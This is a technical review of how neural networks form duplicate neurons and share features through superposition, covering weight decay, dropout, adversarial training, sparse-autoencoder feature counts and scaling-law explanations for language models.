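Weight decay turns neurons indirectly, through the error, because shrinking a vector does not change its direction. Decay keeps pulling the output towards zero, so a small error always remains, at the level where the pull of the data balances the pull of the decay. As the neurons shrink, the output responds less to changes in the weights, so a larger error is needed to keep the balance. The curve q is proportional to the error, so it gets deeper and turns the neurons more strongly. Early in the second stage, its depth grows roughly as e^(2λt), where λ is the strength of the decay. With this experiment's settings, it doubles about every 3,500 updates.

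Weight decay produces copies because the penalty can be higher for scattered neurons than for aligned ones. A network that builds two bends out of 200 different directions can need more total amplitude than one that uses the right two, so decay lowers the total by aligning the neurons. Merging the aligned neurons would not lower the penalty further, because it is the same for any number of copies.

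The equations for late training show what happens to a group that has formed. Decay gradually equalises the lengths of each neuron's input and output weights, and from then on the amplitude A of a neuron changes at the relative rate

(dA/dt)/A = −2(λ + 2s·q(θ)),

where s is the sign of its output weight. Two neurons with the same sign and the same direction have the same rate, so the ratio of their amplitudes stays constant. Neither grows at the expense of the other. If one starts with nine times the amplitude of its copy, it keeps nine times the amplitude. The number of copies and their shares are left over from the initial weights and the early course of training, and say nothing about how important the feature is.

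Some groups may not correspond to anything in the target. With three other target functions, each with three bends, the networks again condensed, but into more directions than the targets contained. The theory also covers only networks with one hidden layer and one input. The evidence for transformers is a single comparison of two runs on a small arithmetic task, one without decay and one with strong decay. With strong decay, the rows of the attention heads' query and key matrices became aligned, and accuracy on combinations absent from training was much higher. Aligned rows mean that a head compares tokens along fewer directions, which is different from neurons in a feed-forward layer becoming copies.

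### Students wider than their teachers

To count copies, an experimenter has to know which neurons are being copied. This is possible when a student network is trained to match the output of a known teacher network. Şimşek and colleagues proved for certain networks that when the student has fewer neurons than the teacher, all but one of its neurons copy one teacher neuron each, and the last averages the remaining teacher neurons. A student with more neurons than the teacher has some left over after matching every teacher neuron.

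*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) lists what the extra neurons can do if the student reproduces the teacher exactly. Every teacher neuron must appear in the student at least once. It can also appear as several copies that share its input weights and have output weights that add up to its own. Other groups of neurons share an arbitrary input direction and have output weights that add up to zero, so their contributions cancel. A neuron with zero input weights contributes a constant, which a later layer can absorb. With ReLU, neurons that point in opposite directions can also combine into a linear function, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

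Small experiments match this list. Sareen and colleagues trained a student of three neurons on a teacher of two until the loss was practically zero. One student neuron reproduced the first teacher neuron. The other two both reproduced the second, with output weights of 6.62 and 3.38 that added up to the teacher's 10.00. In a student of ten neurons, eight formed two groups whose output weights added up to the teacher's values of 10 and 8, and the remaining two cancelled each other. With the activation function used in these tests, every perfect solution consists of splits and cancellations, so finding only these was expected. The uneven split of 6.62 to 3.38 is more informative, and is what one would expect if nothing in the loss favours equal shares.

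The curvature of the loss might slightly favour copies. Sareen and colleagues prove that, in the simplest case of a neuron with one input and one output weight, an equal split leaves the volume of the low-loss region around the solution unchanged, ignoring directions that do not affect the output, while an unequal split shrinks it. By their formula, a 90-to-10 split has about 78 percent of the volume of an equal one. Gradient descent with noise tends to settle in larger regions, but they say they have shown only which solutions exist, not which ones training reaches.

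Larger students rarely reach exactly zero loss. According to Martinelli and colleagues, such students contain approximate duplicates of the teacher's neurons, along with other neurons that point in arbitrary directions and differ from one student to the next. To reconstruct unknown teachers, they trained several students, pooled all their neurons, and kept only the directions that recurred across students. With students four times as wide as the teacher, this recovered 118 of 150 synthetic teachers, 111 of them with exactly the right number of neurons. It also worked, with varying accuracy, for networks trained on images. The reconstruction of a 128-neuron tanh network trained on handwritten digits had 4 percent too many neurons, while that of a 64-neuron ReLU network trained on colour photographs had almost twice as many as it should. These results are good evidence that wide students contain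 their teacher's neurons, but weaker evidence that they duplicate them, because a direction can recur across students even if each student has it only once.

*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer measure of how approximate the duplicates are. Its student networks learned online, from a stream of new examples rather than a fixed training set. Ten student neurons ended up as near copies of two teacher neurons. The average mismatch was 0.04, which corresponds to an angle of a little over two degrees between a student neuron's weights and those of the teacher neuron it copied.

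Even this small mismatch made the copies harder to identify. Mele and colleagues searched for the subset of neurons that best preserves the statistics of the whole layer, using only whether each neuron was positive or negative on each input. For exact copies, the best subset of two contained one neuron for each teacher neuron. In the trained student, the best subset needed at least four neurons to represent both teacher neurons equally. In a student of 25 neurons with a teacher of five, it needed 15 to represent all five equally. A method that looks for copies in the activations may therefore treat each copy's small errors as information.

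However, Mele and colleagues fixed all output weights at equal values and trained only the input weights. With ten student neurons and two teacher neurons, each student neuron can supply only about a fifth of one teacher neuron's contribution, so matching one teacher neuron takes five of them. The student could not have represented the feature with one neuron and silenced the other four. The experiments show that neurons with the same job converge on the same weights, but not that a network would form these copies if its output weights could also be trained.

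In one network from the same study, the spare neurons provided a second way of solving the task instead of becoming copies. The network had 30 hidden neurons and learned to tell signals with long-range correlations from signals with short-range ones. Half of the neurons developed weights concentrated on a small stretch of the input, and the other half developed weights that alternated in sign across all of it. Either half could separate the two classes without the other once the researchers had readjusted the output threshold.

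### Clones in wide image classifiers

Real datasets have no teacher to compare against, so researchers have to look for duplication in other ways. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* tested whether part of a layer can do the job of the whole. The researchers took a trained image classifier, kept a random group of neurons in its last hidden layer, set the others to zero and measured accuracy without retraining. They did this 500 times for each group size.

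| Task | Neurons in the layer | Smallest group that still fits the training data | Number of such groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

Below the critical size, each additional neuron improved accuracy a lot. Above it, the group's error on new images behaved like that of a complete network of the same width. As neurons were added, the error approached that of an ensemble of 20 networks, and the gap between the two shrank as the inverse square root of the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons halved the gap.

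Averaging independent estimates of the same quantity should produce an inverse square root, so the researchers called the groups clones. They then checked this interpretation in a second way. A linear formula could predict the activations of the entire layer almost perfectly from those of one group, and the small remaining errors were practically uncorrelated from neuron to neuron. If the group had missed a feature, the errors would have been correlated, because every neuron that depended on that feature would have been off at the same time.

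Clones appeared only when the network was trained with weight decay, reached zero training error, and was wide enough outside its last layer. Without weight decay, the groups' error did not follow the inverse square root, and their prediction errors stayed correlated throughout training. This fits the finding that decay aligns scattered neurons. In the network trained on CIFAR-10, the full layer reached zero training error at about epoch 160, and the larger groups reached it over the next 20 epochs. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network produced no clones and no improvement.

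The experiment establishes that a layer contains clones, which are groups of dozens or hundreds of neurons that duplicate one another, but it leaves open whether any single neuron has a duplicate. For example, 100 neurons could carry ten features, with each neuron being a different random mixture of all ten. No two neurons would be alike, but ten of them would generally be enough to recover all ten features. If the output weights were also spread evenly over the layer, a large random group would produce roughly the right answer by itself, and larger groups would do better. The real layers could well be like this, since the researchers estimated that the layers' activations varied along only about 2, 12 and 14 dimensions in the three tasks, far fewer than the number of neurons in a clone.

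### Prunable units and redundant units

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a unit can be spare. A unit is a neuron or, in a convolutional network, a filter. It is prunable if the network's output stays nearly the same without it, and redundant if its activation is a linear combination of the activations of other units in its layer. An exact copy is redundant, but so is a neuron whose activation always equals the sum of two others.

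Neither property implies the other. Take a layer with activations u and output weights θ, and double its width:

- If the new units repeat u and have output weights of zero, they are both redundant and prunable.
- If the new units compute something unrelated to u and have output weights of zero, they are prunable but not redundant.
- If the new units repeat u, and the output weights are (θ + b)/2 for the old units and (θ − b)/2 for the new ones, the total is still θ. Every unit is redundant, but when b is large, removing one of them changes the output drastically.

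Casper and colleagues measured prunability and redundancy in networks from a quarter to four times the standard width. For prunability, they counted how many randomly chosen units they could remove before 20 percent of the predicted labels changed. For redundancy, they took the number of units in a layer and subtracted the number of dimensions needed to explain 95 percent of the variance in its activations. In almost every type of network, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. Width alone does not explain this, since both numbers should grow only in proportion to width in untrained networks. The number of units that were neither prunable nor redundant also grew, but more slowly.

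The kind of spare unit that appeared depended on the variance of the initial weights. In otherwise identical networks trained on CIFAR-10, one variance led mainly to prunable units as width increased, and another led mainly to redundant units. Test accuracy held up in both cases. A researcher who only removed units would have found much more spare capacity in the first set than in the second, although both sets had it.

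Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation, however, made only a modest difference. This is compatible with the clone experiments, in which weight decay was essential, because the two studies measured different things. A unit can be a linear combination of others without belonging to a group that gives the right answer by itself. It is plausible that width alone makes many neurons linearly dependent, and that weight decay turns this dependence into interchangeable groups. Nobody has tested this directly in the same networks.

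Networks that had memorised images with random labels also had spare units, so having spare units doesn't show that a network has learned something general.

Later work found that the amount of redundancy depends heavily on the task. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) chose random neurons from the second-to-last layer of networks trained on ImageNet and trained a new linear classifier on them for a different task. For a ResNet50 with 2,048 such neurons, a classifier using a random 20 percent of them came within about 5 percentage points of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. To keep 90 percent of the full accuracy, the classifier needed about a tenth of the layer's neurons on CIFAR-10, about half on CIFAR-100 and about four fifths on a dataset with 102 kinds of flower.

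Nanda and colleagues call this diffused redundancy, because almost any random selection of neurons works equally well if it is large enough. Above that size, k random neurons did about as well as the k directions along which the layer varied most. This resembles the mixture of ten features over 100 neurons more than a set of twins. Training methods that discourage correlations between neurons should have broken up pairs with the same response, but they did not reduce the redundancy, which is further evidence against twins.

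### Language models and zero training error

If clones require zero training error, language models should not have them. A language model is typically trained on most of its text only once, so it has little opportunity to memorise it. Without memorising the text, even a perfect model could not predict every next token with certainty, because the same words continue differently in different texts.

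The closest test among the image classifiers supports this expectation. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* includes a series of ResNet50 models trained on ImageNet, the widest with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer. That network still misclassified about 8 percent of its training images, and it showed none of the signs of clones. Half of the layer's neurons could not reconstruct the other half. Nanda and colleagues did find redundancy in a standard ResNet50, but they used a less demanding test. They checked whether part of the layer held enough information for a new classifier to solve a simpler task, whereas this test checked whether part of the layer could replace all of it on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

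Copies may appear once a layer has run out of useful features to learn, whether or not it has memorised anything. Zero training error may only be a symptom of this. The student networks that Mele and colleagues trained online had no fixed set of examples to memorise, but they still developed near copies. Their target was simple enough for two or five neurons to represent completely. In an image classifier, zero training error likewise shows that the network has found every feature it needs for its training set. The ImageNet models had not found every feature they needed, and each additional neuron could still reduce their error.

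This condition is much harder to check for a language model, because its remaining loss is a single number that combines the uncertainty of language itself, which no amount of width can remove, with the loss from features the model has not learned. If the second part is close to zero, the model could have many copies even though its total loss is well above zero. If the second part is large, extra neurons can still reduce the loss more by learning new features than by copying existing ones.

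Direct evidence from language models has to come from their neurons. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dalvi and others, which found that, in two pre-trained language models, a much smaller set of neurons was enough for good performance on particular tasks. But Dalvi and colleagues selected those neurons separately for each task, from all layers. A task such as sorting sentences into a few categories needs only a small part of what a language model represents, so the neurons left out may have carried features the task did not require, rather than copies of the features it did.

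## What moves a network between sharing and copying

The weight decay penalty is the same whether one neuron carries a feature or fifty do, so weight decay alone doesn't favor copies. Noise inside the network does favor them. If neurons fail at random, a feature that depends on one neuron disappears whenever that neuron fails, while a feature spread over many neurons only gets weaker. But neurons that carry copies are not available for other features, so noise might also reduce the number of features a network can hold.

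### Why dropout rewards copies

Dropout adds this kind of noise on purpose. At every training step, each neuron keeps its activation with probability q and otherwise outputs zero. Dropout then multiplies the surviving activations by 1/q to keep the average output the same.

Suppose that k equal neurons carry a signal s, so that each contributes s/k. Let bᵢ be 1 if neuron i survives and 0 if it does not. The next layer receives

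ŝ = Σᵢ (bᵢ/q)(s/k).

Each bᵢ has mean q and variance q(1 − q), so the mean of ŝ is s. Neurons drop out independently, so their variances add up:

Var(ŝ) = k · (s²/k²) · q(1 − q)/q² = (1 − q)/q · s²/k.

With q = 0.5 and a single neuron, the next layer receives either 0 or 2s, and the standard deviation equals the signal. The standard deviation falls to half the signal with four neurons and a tenth with 100.

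Under a squared-error loss, this variance adds directly to the loss, so adding copies lowers the loss. Dropout also affects how much of the signal each copy supplies, which weight decay does not determine. If copy i supplies a fraction pᵢ of the signal, the variance is (1 − q)/q · s² Σpᵢ², which is lowest when the shares are equal. Compared with a single neuron, two equal copies halve the variance, but a 90-to-10 split reduces it by only 18 percent.

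Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, extend this to a whole layer of linear neurons. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, dropout amounts to adding the penalty

(1 − q)/q · Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

to the ordinary loss, where vᵢ and uᵢ are the input and output weights of neuron i. Each term is the square of the neuron's amplitude. They prove that in the best network, all neurons have the same amplitude. For a given total amplitude, the penalty is then inversely proportional to the number of neurons.

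Neurons can have equal amplitudes without being exact copies. Four neurons could carry two features a and b as a, a, b and b, or as a, b, a + b and a − b, with the last two scaled down to the same amplitude as the others. The dropout penalty is the same for both arrangements, so in a linear network dropout favours spreading features over many neurons but does not specifically favour exact copies. In nonlinear networks it also promotes condensation, according to the overview by Xu and colleagues.

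Copies can also help after training, when every neuron is active. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, study two student neurons that learn one teacher neuron from noisy labels. Without dropout, both neurons learn from the same examples and pick up similar errors. Dropout makes each neuron miss some examples, so their errors are less correlated and partly cancel when the network adds their outputs, an effect called ensemble averaging. When each neuron was active in 68 percent of training steps, the one they tracked matched the teacher less closely than it did without dropout, but the whole network was more accurate. As in the experiments of Mele and colleagues, the output weights were fixed, so the network had to use both neurons.

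Strong dropout can stop neurons from specialising. For students as wide as their teachers, Mori and Mignacco calculate a critical survival probability, below which every student neuron continues to overlap equally with all teacher neurons. Such a layer is both polysemantic and redundant, because every neuron responds to the same mixture of all the teacher's features.

### Codes that survive erasure

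*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats a dropout layer as a communication channel that erases a fraction of its neurons. If each feature has only one neuron, erasing that neuron erases the feature. A dense superposition code has no protection either, because it uses every available pattern of activations for a different message. A redundant code in which neurons take part in several features can recover the erased information.

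Four neurons can store two features, a and b, as the copies a, a, b and b or as the mixtures a, b, a + b and a − b. The copies survive any single erasure, but two of the six possible pairs of erasures destroy a feature. The mixtures survive any two erasures, since any two of their values determine both features. The neurons storing a + b and a − b are polysemantic, even though the layer has twice as many neurons as features. The mixtures need a more elaborate decoder that detects which neurons are missing and adjusts its calculation, whereas with copies the next layer only needs to add up the values it receives for each feature.

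Redundancy matters more in deeper networks. If a layer could carry an amount of information C without noise, a code with no redundancy retains about C(1 − D)^N after N layers with dropout rate D, because each layer erases a fraction D of what is left. A redundant code that corrects its errors at every layer can still carry about C(1 − D) after all N layers. With 20 percent dropout and ten layers, the first code retains about 11 percent of C and the second can carry about 80 percent. The proof compares dropout with an erasure channel, in which each symbol either arrives intact or is visibly missing. Dropout is slightly worse because a zero could be either a dropped neuron or the true value, but this hardly matters when activations have high precision.

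This shows that suitable codes exist, but training may not find them. Marshall and Kirchner found that a deep network trained to preserve its input through dropout avoided the exponential loss. In image autoencoders, more dropout also concentrated the activations' variance in fewer directions, which they interpret as redundancy. However, a layer that represented fewer features could show the same concentration, so one has to count the features to tell the two apart.

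### Counting effective features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to count features. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a layer's activation vector for each input as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat each dictionary entry, called a latent, as an estimate of one of the network's features.

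Let pᵢ be latent i's share of the total activation of all latents, summed over many inputs. The entropy of these shares is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The number of effective features is

F = e^H,

and for a layer of N neurons, the measure of superposition is ψ = F/N. Ten equally active latents give F = 10. Two latents with shares of 90 and 10 percent give F = 1.4, because F gives little weight to latents that are rarely or weakly active.

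Bereska and colleagues describe F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so that ψ above 1 indicates superposition. The example with two latents shows that this is not literally true, because two independent features need two neurons to avoid overlap even if one of them is rarely active. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way, rather than as an absolute count.

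F also depends on the autoencoder. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, F levelled off as the dictionary grew only if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept rising as the autoencoder split features into finer pieces. In toy models with 20 features and five neurons, ψ measured through an autoencoder correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the weights.

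F behaved most like a true count in small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences of digits. Some came from Tracr, a compiler that turns readable programs into transformer weights, and others were trained in the ordinary way. Both kinds had about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal model had 45 dimensions, so its ψ was about 0.3. As Bereska and colleagues compressed it into fewer dimensions, ψ rose to 1 and stayed there, with F falling along with N until performance eventually collapsed. They suggest that these tasks need the same features on almost every input, which prevents superposition as it does in the toy models. They did not test this by varying task sparsity.

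The counts for language models are less certain. In Pythia-70M, a small model with a 512-dimensional stream, F peaked at the output of an early feed-forward layer. The paper's text reports 5,600 effective features at that layer out of 21,000 active latents, or about 11 per dimension. A figure caption gives 10,000 for the same layer, or about 20 per dimension, and the text also uses the factor of 20 elsewhere. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Both figures are far above 1, but this is evidence of superposition only if the latents correspond to features of the network. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

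### Fewer features under dropout

Bereska and colleagues measured the effect of dropout on networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons. Each input contained four bits for each of three tasks, plus a code that selected one task. The network had to decide whether that task's four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 90 percent, F fell steadily, by up to 50 percent. Narrow networks lost features more sharply than wide ones.

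One proposal is that dropout forces each feature to occupy several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features, so the network stops representing the less essential ones.

The linear theory of Mianjy and colleagues gives this idea some support. Suppose an autoencoder with 50 percent dropout should reproduce four features at full strength and twelve others at 0.15 of full strength. With 16 neurons, each feature could have its own, but according to their formula the best network spreads the four strong features over all 16 neurons and drops the other twelve. Giving each feature its own neuron would double the total loss because of the noise in the strong features, even with the weak features kept at their best level, half their target strength. With 128 neurons, the best network keeps all 16 features. In this model, then, spreading out the strong features crowds out the weak ones only when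 the layer is narrow.

But F cannot show whether this happened in the parity networks, because it does not count copies. Suppose a layer of 16 neurons represents eight equally active features with one neuron each, and the other eight neurons are silent. Then F is 8 and ψ is 0.5. If the silent neurons become copies, so that each feature has two neurons, the activation vector still contains eight features in eight directions, and F and ψ stay the same. Imperfect copies could raise F if the autoencoder gave them separate latents. Bereska and colleagues list redundant encoding among the cases in which their measure can fail. The copying explanation of the dropout result is therefore a hypothesis.

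Accuracy fell along with F, so another possible explanation is that some networks may have had fewer features because they had learned less of the task. In a layer of 16 neurons with 90 percent dropout, an average of only 1.6 neurons are active in each training step, which is very few for computing the parity of four bits. F can also fall without any noise. In a network learning addition modulo 53, Bereska and colleagues saw F drop sharply when the network went from memorising examples to a general solution.

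Dropout can also make overlap itself more harmful. *Superposition and Dropout* adds dropout to the toy model with five features and two dimensions, where the features are known, so no autoencoder is needed to find them. At a dropout rate of 40 percent, the network never formed the pentagon, however sparse the features were. It formed only two opposite pairs of features, each pair aligned with one neuron. It therefore stored four features instead of five and made no copies of them.

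The pentagon is fragile because its features depend on both neurons together. The feature at 72 degrees, for example, has coordinates 0.31 and 0.95. When this feature is present and both neurons are active, its reading is 1 and the reading for the feature at 0 degrees is 0.31. If the second neuron drops out, the reading for the 72-degree feature falls to 0.10 while the other stays at 0.31, so the network detects the wrong feature. A copied feature only gets weaker when a neuron drops out.

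A similar experiment, *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model*, found that features lined up with single neurons once the dropout rate exceeded about 50 percent. The number of dimensions per feature generally rose with dropout, though it sometimes fell at low rates. *Superposition and Dropout* also found an exception, in which dropout encouraged weak representations of the less important features when features were dense and differed in importance. At high sparsity, lower accuracy does not fully explain why dropout reduced superposition, because a network trained without dropout to the same, poorer performance still had much more of it.

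To test the copying hypothesis, researchers would have to measure features and copies in the same networks. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) did something close to this in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, using networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons. They separated redundancy, the information that several neurons each provide on their own, from information that only one neuron or only a combination of neurons provides. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers. In a task that required the network to repeat the first of two input bits, dropout also removed information about the second bit. The networks trained with dropout on this task maintained their performance until the researchers had deleted more than half of the neurons.

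These networks became more redundant and lost information at the same time, as the hypothesis predicts. But the second bit probably didn't disappear for lack of room, since ten neurons can easily hold two bits. Proca and colleagues suggest that dropout makes irrelevant information riskier, because that information can disturb the output when dropout removes a neuron that normally regulates it.

A simple check for the parity networks would be to compare neurons' input and output weights and count how many neurons carry each feature, using networks of equal accuracy. If copies use up the capacity, the number of copies per feature should rise as F falls, and in wide networks F should hold steady until the spare neurons run out. A stronger test would combine dropout with a penalty on neurons that have similar weights. If F still fell as much, copies could not be the main reason.

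### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network on inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to cause errors. Copies should help much less here than under dropout, because two neurons with the same input weights respond identically to an altered input. They make the same error, and adding their outputs does not cancel it. To become more robust, a network needs features that the attack affects less.

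Elhage and colleagues predicted that adversarial training would reduce superposition, because attackers can exploit interference. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise or lower the number of effective features, F. They summarised each experiment as a slope, the change in F per unit of attack strength, divided by F without adversarial training. A slope of 1 means that at an attack strength of 0.3, F is 30 percent higher than without it.

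| What varied | Range | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes | −0.75 per step |
| Width of networks with one hidden layer | 8 to 512 neurons, or 8 to 64 filters | +0.22 per unit of log width |
| Width of ResNet-18 | 1/4 to 2 times the standard width | +31 per unit of log width |

F rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes but fell by up to 60 percent with ten. On handwritten digits, networks with 8 to 32 hidden neurons lost features, while networks with 128 to 512 gained them. Bereska and colleagues call these two regimes scarcity and abundance, and argue that the ratio of task demands to capacity determines which one occurs. Both occurred within ResNet-18, where early layers lost up to half of their effective features while F in late layers increased as much as fourfold. The increase in late layers disappeared when the network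 was a quarter of the standard width.

The sizes of the ResNet slopes can't be compared with those of the others. At double width the ResNet slopes approached 80. A slope of 80 would mean a 25-fold increase at an attack strength of 0.3, far more than the largest growth in any layer. The attacks on this network took ten steps of 2/255 each, so they could not have changed any pixel by more than about 0.08. The regimes also have exceptions. In three-class tasks, moderate attacks raised F and stronger ones lowered it, and some networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three.

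The gains in wide networks suggest that how much spare capacity a network has depends on what it is trained to do. A layer may have more neurons than it needs to classify clean images, but still use the extra ones to classify attacked images.

The losses in narrow networks are harder to interpret, because adversarial training can also remove features that a network has room for. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Thirty features were strong, with values up to 6, and seventy were weak, with values up to 0.2. At sparsities of 88 and 90 percent, ordinary training stored all 100 features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the seventy weak ones at every sparsity tested. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training removes the features that attacks can easily disrupt, which reduces superposition.

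The design made this outcome very likely because the attacker could change each input by a tenth of the average input length, or about 0.9 at 90 percent sparsity, which is more than four times the largest value of a weak feature. Still, the network stored seventy fewer features than it could have, so a fall in F under attack is not enough to show that a network has run out of room. Elimadi tested only one width, so the experiment does not explain why wide networks gained features where narrow ones lost them.

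## What scaling measurements say about large language models

Unlike in a toy network, researchers don't know how many features a large language model has or how many neurons carry each one. They can get indirect evidence from how fast a model's error falls as the model grows, since interference between features and averaging over copies should both affect that rate.

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Across many models, it follows a scaling law,

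L = A/N^α + B/D^β + L₀,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the uncertainty of language itself. The best-known fit, from the 2022 study by Hoffmann and others that introduced the model Chinchilla, has α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A theory of how models use their capacity should be able to explain the first exponent.

### Overlap and width in a toy model

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) adapts the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to study scaling. The network again compresses n features into m dimensions and restores them through a ReLU. All features matter equally, but some occur more often than others. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and when active it takes a random value between 0 and 2.

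Changing the weight decay controls how much the features overlap. Ordinary decay shrinks every feature's direction vector, and the vectors of rare features end up near zero. This produces weak superposition, in which the network stores roughly the m most frequent features with little interference and drops the rest. Negative weight decay instead pulls every vector towards length 1, so even rare features keep a direction. This produces strong superposition, in which the network stores all n features and their directions overlap.

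Under weak superposition, the loss is the cost of the dropped features. The average squared strength of an active feature is 4/3, so a network that stores the r most frequent features has a loss of about

L ≈ (4/3) Σᵢ>ᵣ pᵢ.

How quickly the loss falls with width m depends on the feature frequencies pᵢ. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1 and a long tail of rare features, the loss falls as 1/m^(a−1). With a = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 13 percent.

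Under strong superposition, the loss comes from the overlaps. An active feature j adds an error of about (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² to the reading of feature i. The ReLU and the constants b remove part of this error but don't change how it scales with width, so the scaling depends on how small the overlaps can be.

The Welch bound sets the limit. For ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, with ν larger than m,

max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))].

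The bound follows from the ν × ν matrix of dot products between the vectors. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to ν. At most m of them can be nonzero, because the vectors have only m dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when those m are equal, so it is at least ν²/m. This sum also equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting the ν ones on the diagonal and dividing by the ν(ν − 1) remaining entries gives a mean squared overlap of at least (ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)), and the largest squared overlap cannot be below the mean. For five vectors in two dimensions, the minimum mean is 0.375, which the pentagon attains.

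When vectors greatly outnumber dimensions, the minimum average squared overlap between them approaches 1/m, where m is the width (the number of dimensions). Doubling the width then halves the squared overlaps and therefore the loss, more or less regardless of how often each feature occurs.

The experiments fit this prediction. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, using three distributions of feature frequency. Under strong superposition, the loss fell as a power of the width, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. Under weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

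Even in toy models, the exponent is not always 1. When frequencies fall off steeply, with a above about 1.5, it rises to roughly 2(a − 1). A related toy model in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) has a width exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01. Guo and colleagues varied the width at fixed weight decay and found that the loss fell as 1/m only above the critical width at which the network stores every feature. Narrower networks were also in superposition, but their loss fell more slowly, so overlap alone is not enough to produce the 1/m law.

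### The same exponent in language models

To apply the theory to language models, Liu and colleagues treated every token in the vocabulary as a feature. Each token's direction is its row of m numbers in the unembedding matrix. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with up to about 70 billion parameters.

No token had a row of length zero, so they concluded that the models are in strong superposition. After scaling each row to length 1, they found that the mean squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/m, although the data were too noisy to fit a line. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1, within the range where the toy model predicts that loss falls as 1/m.

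They then measured each model's loss on four text datasets and fitted

L = C/m^α + constant,

with the same C and α throughout and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of family and dataset. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. Converting the Chinchilla law from parameters to width gave a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06.

The toy model needed negative weight decay to reach strong superposition reliably, so it is unclear why language models would be in strong superposition. Liu and colleagues don't answer this, but they suggest that the loss function may be responsible. The loss used for language models is lower when even an unimportant token has a direction that points away from the others, because this keeps the token's probability low when it doesn't belong.

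The exponent also combines the effects of width and depth. Larger models in each family are usually deeper as well as wider, so a fit on width alone attributes the benefit of extra layers to width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the two contributions should be similar in well-proportioned models, but their data cannot separate them.

### A rival explanation with spare neurons

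A toy model without superposition predicts the same law. In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to compute y = x². A penalty on the weights kept unneeded neurons inactive. When they made accuracy more important relative to the penalty, the network used more neurons, and its error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number in use.

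Next, the network had to square two separate inputs. Each active neuron was used for only one input, so there was no superposition. As the number of active neurons grew, the ratio between the sizes of the two groups stayed constant. Song and colleagues show that an optimal division would also keep this ratio constant. If the two subtasks have losses a/n₁ and b/n₂ and share n neurons, the best split is in the ratio √a to √b, whatever n is. The total loss is then (√a + √b)²/n, so the combined task follows the same 1/n law as each subtask.

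To get from neurons to parameters, Song and colleagues assumed that the number of neurons per subtask and the depth both grow in proportion to width. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width, so the number of parameters N is proportional to width² × depth, or width³. A loss that falls as 1/width therefore falls as 1/N^(1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is very close to Chinchilla's 0.34, though they concede that the match could be a coincidence. The superposition account gives the same exponent for models whose depth grows with their width.

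In an earlier study of the same squaring task, *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark (2023) found that the two neurons in the best two-neuron networks were mirror images, with opposite input weights and the same constant. They called such small, successful subnetworks lottery tickets and proposed a mechanism in which a wide network contains many of them and averages their outputs. If n tickets have independent errors of equal size, averaging their outputs divides the squared error by n.

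A comparison of networks with the result expected from averaging two networks of half the width supports this. At width 2, the whole network did much better than that average. At widths 20 and 40, it did about equally well, as expected if extra neurons only provide more subnetworks ("lottery tickets") to average.

However, the paper's abstract now opens with the statement that "the theory in this paper is questionable", although its authors stand by the experiments. The theory depends on independent errors, and they had already noted that the tickets were highly correlated. Song and colleagues, who include the earlier paper's two authors, then tested the idea in their own networks by pairing up the mirrored neurons and comparing the errors of different pairs. Most correlations were close to +1 or −1, whereas independent errors would have correlations near zero. They concluded that ensembling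 did not explain their result. The inverse law has been observed for this task, but its cause has not been established.

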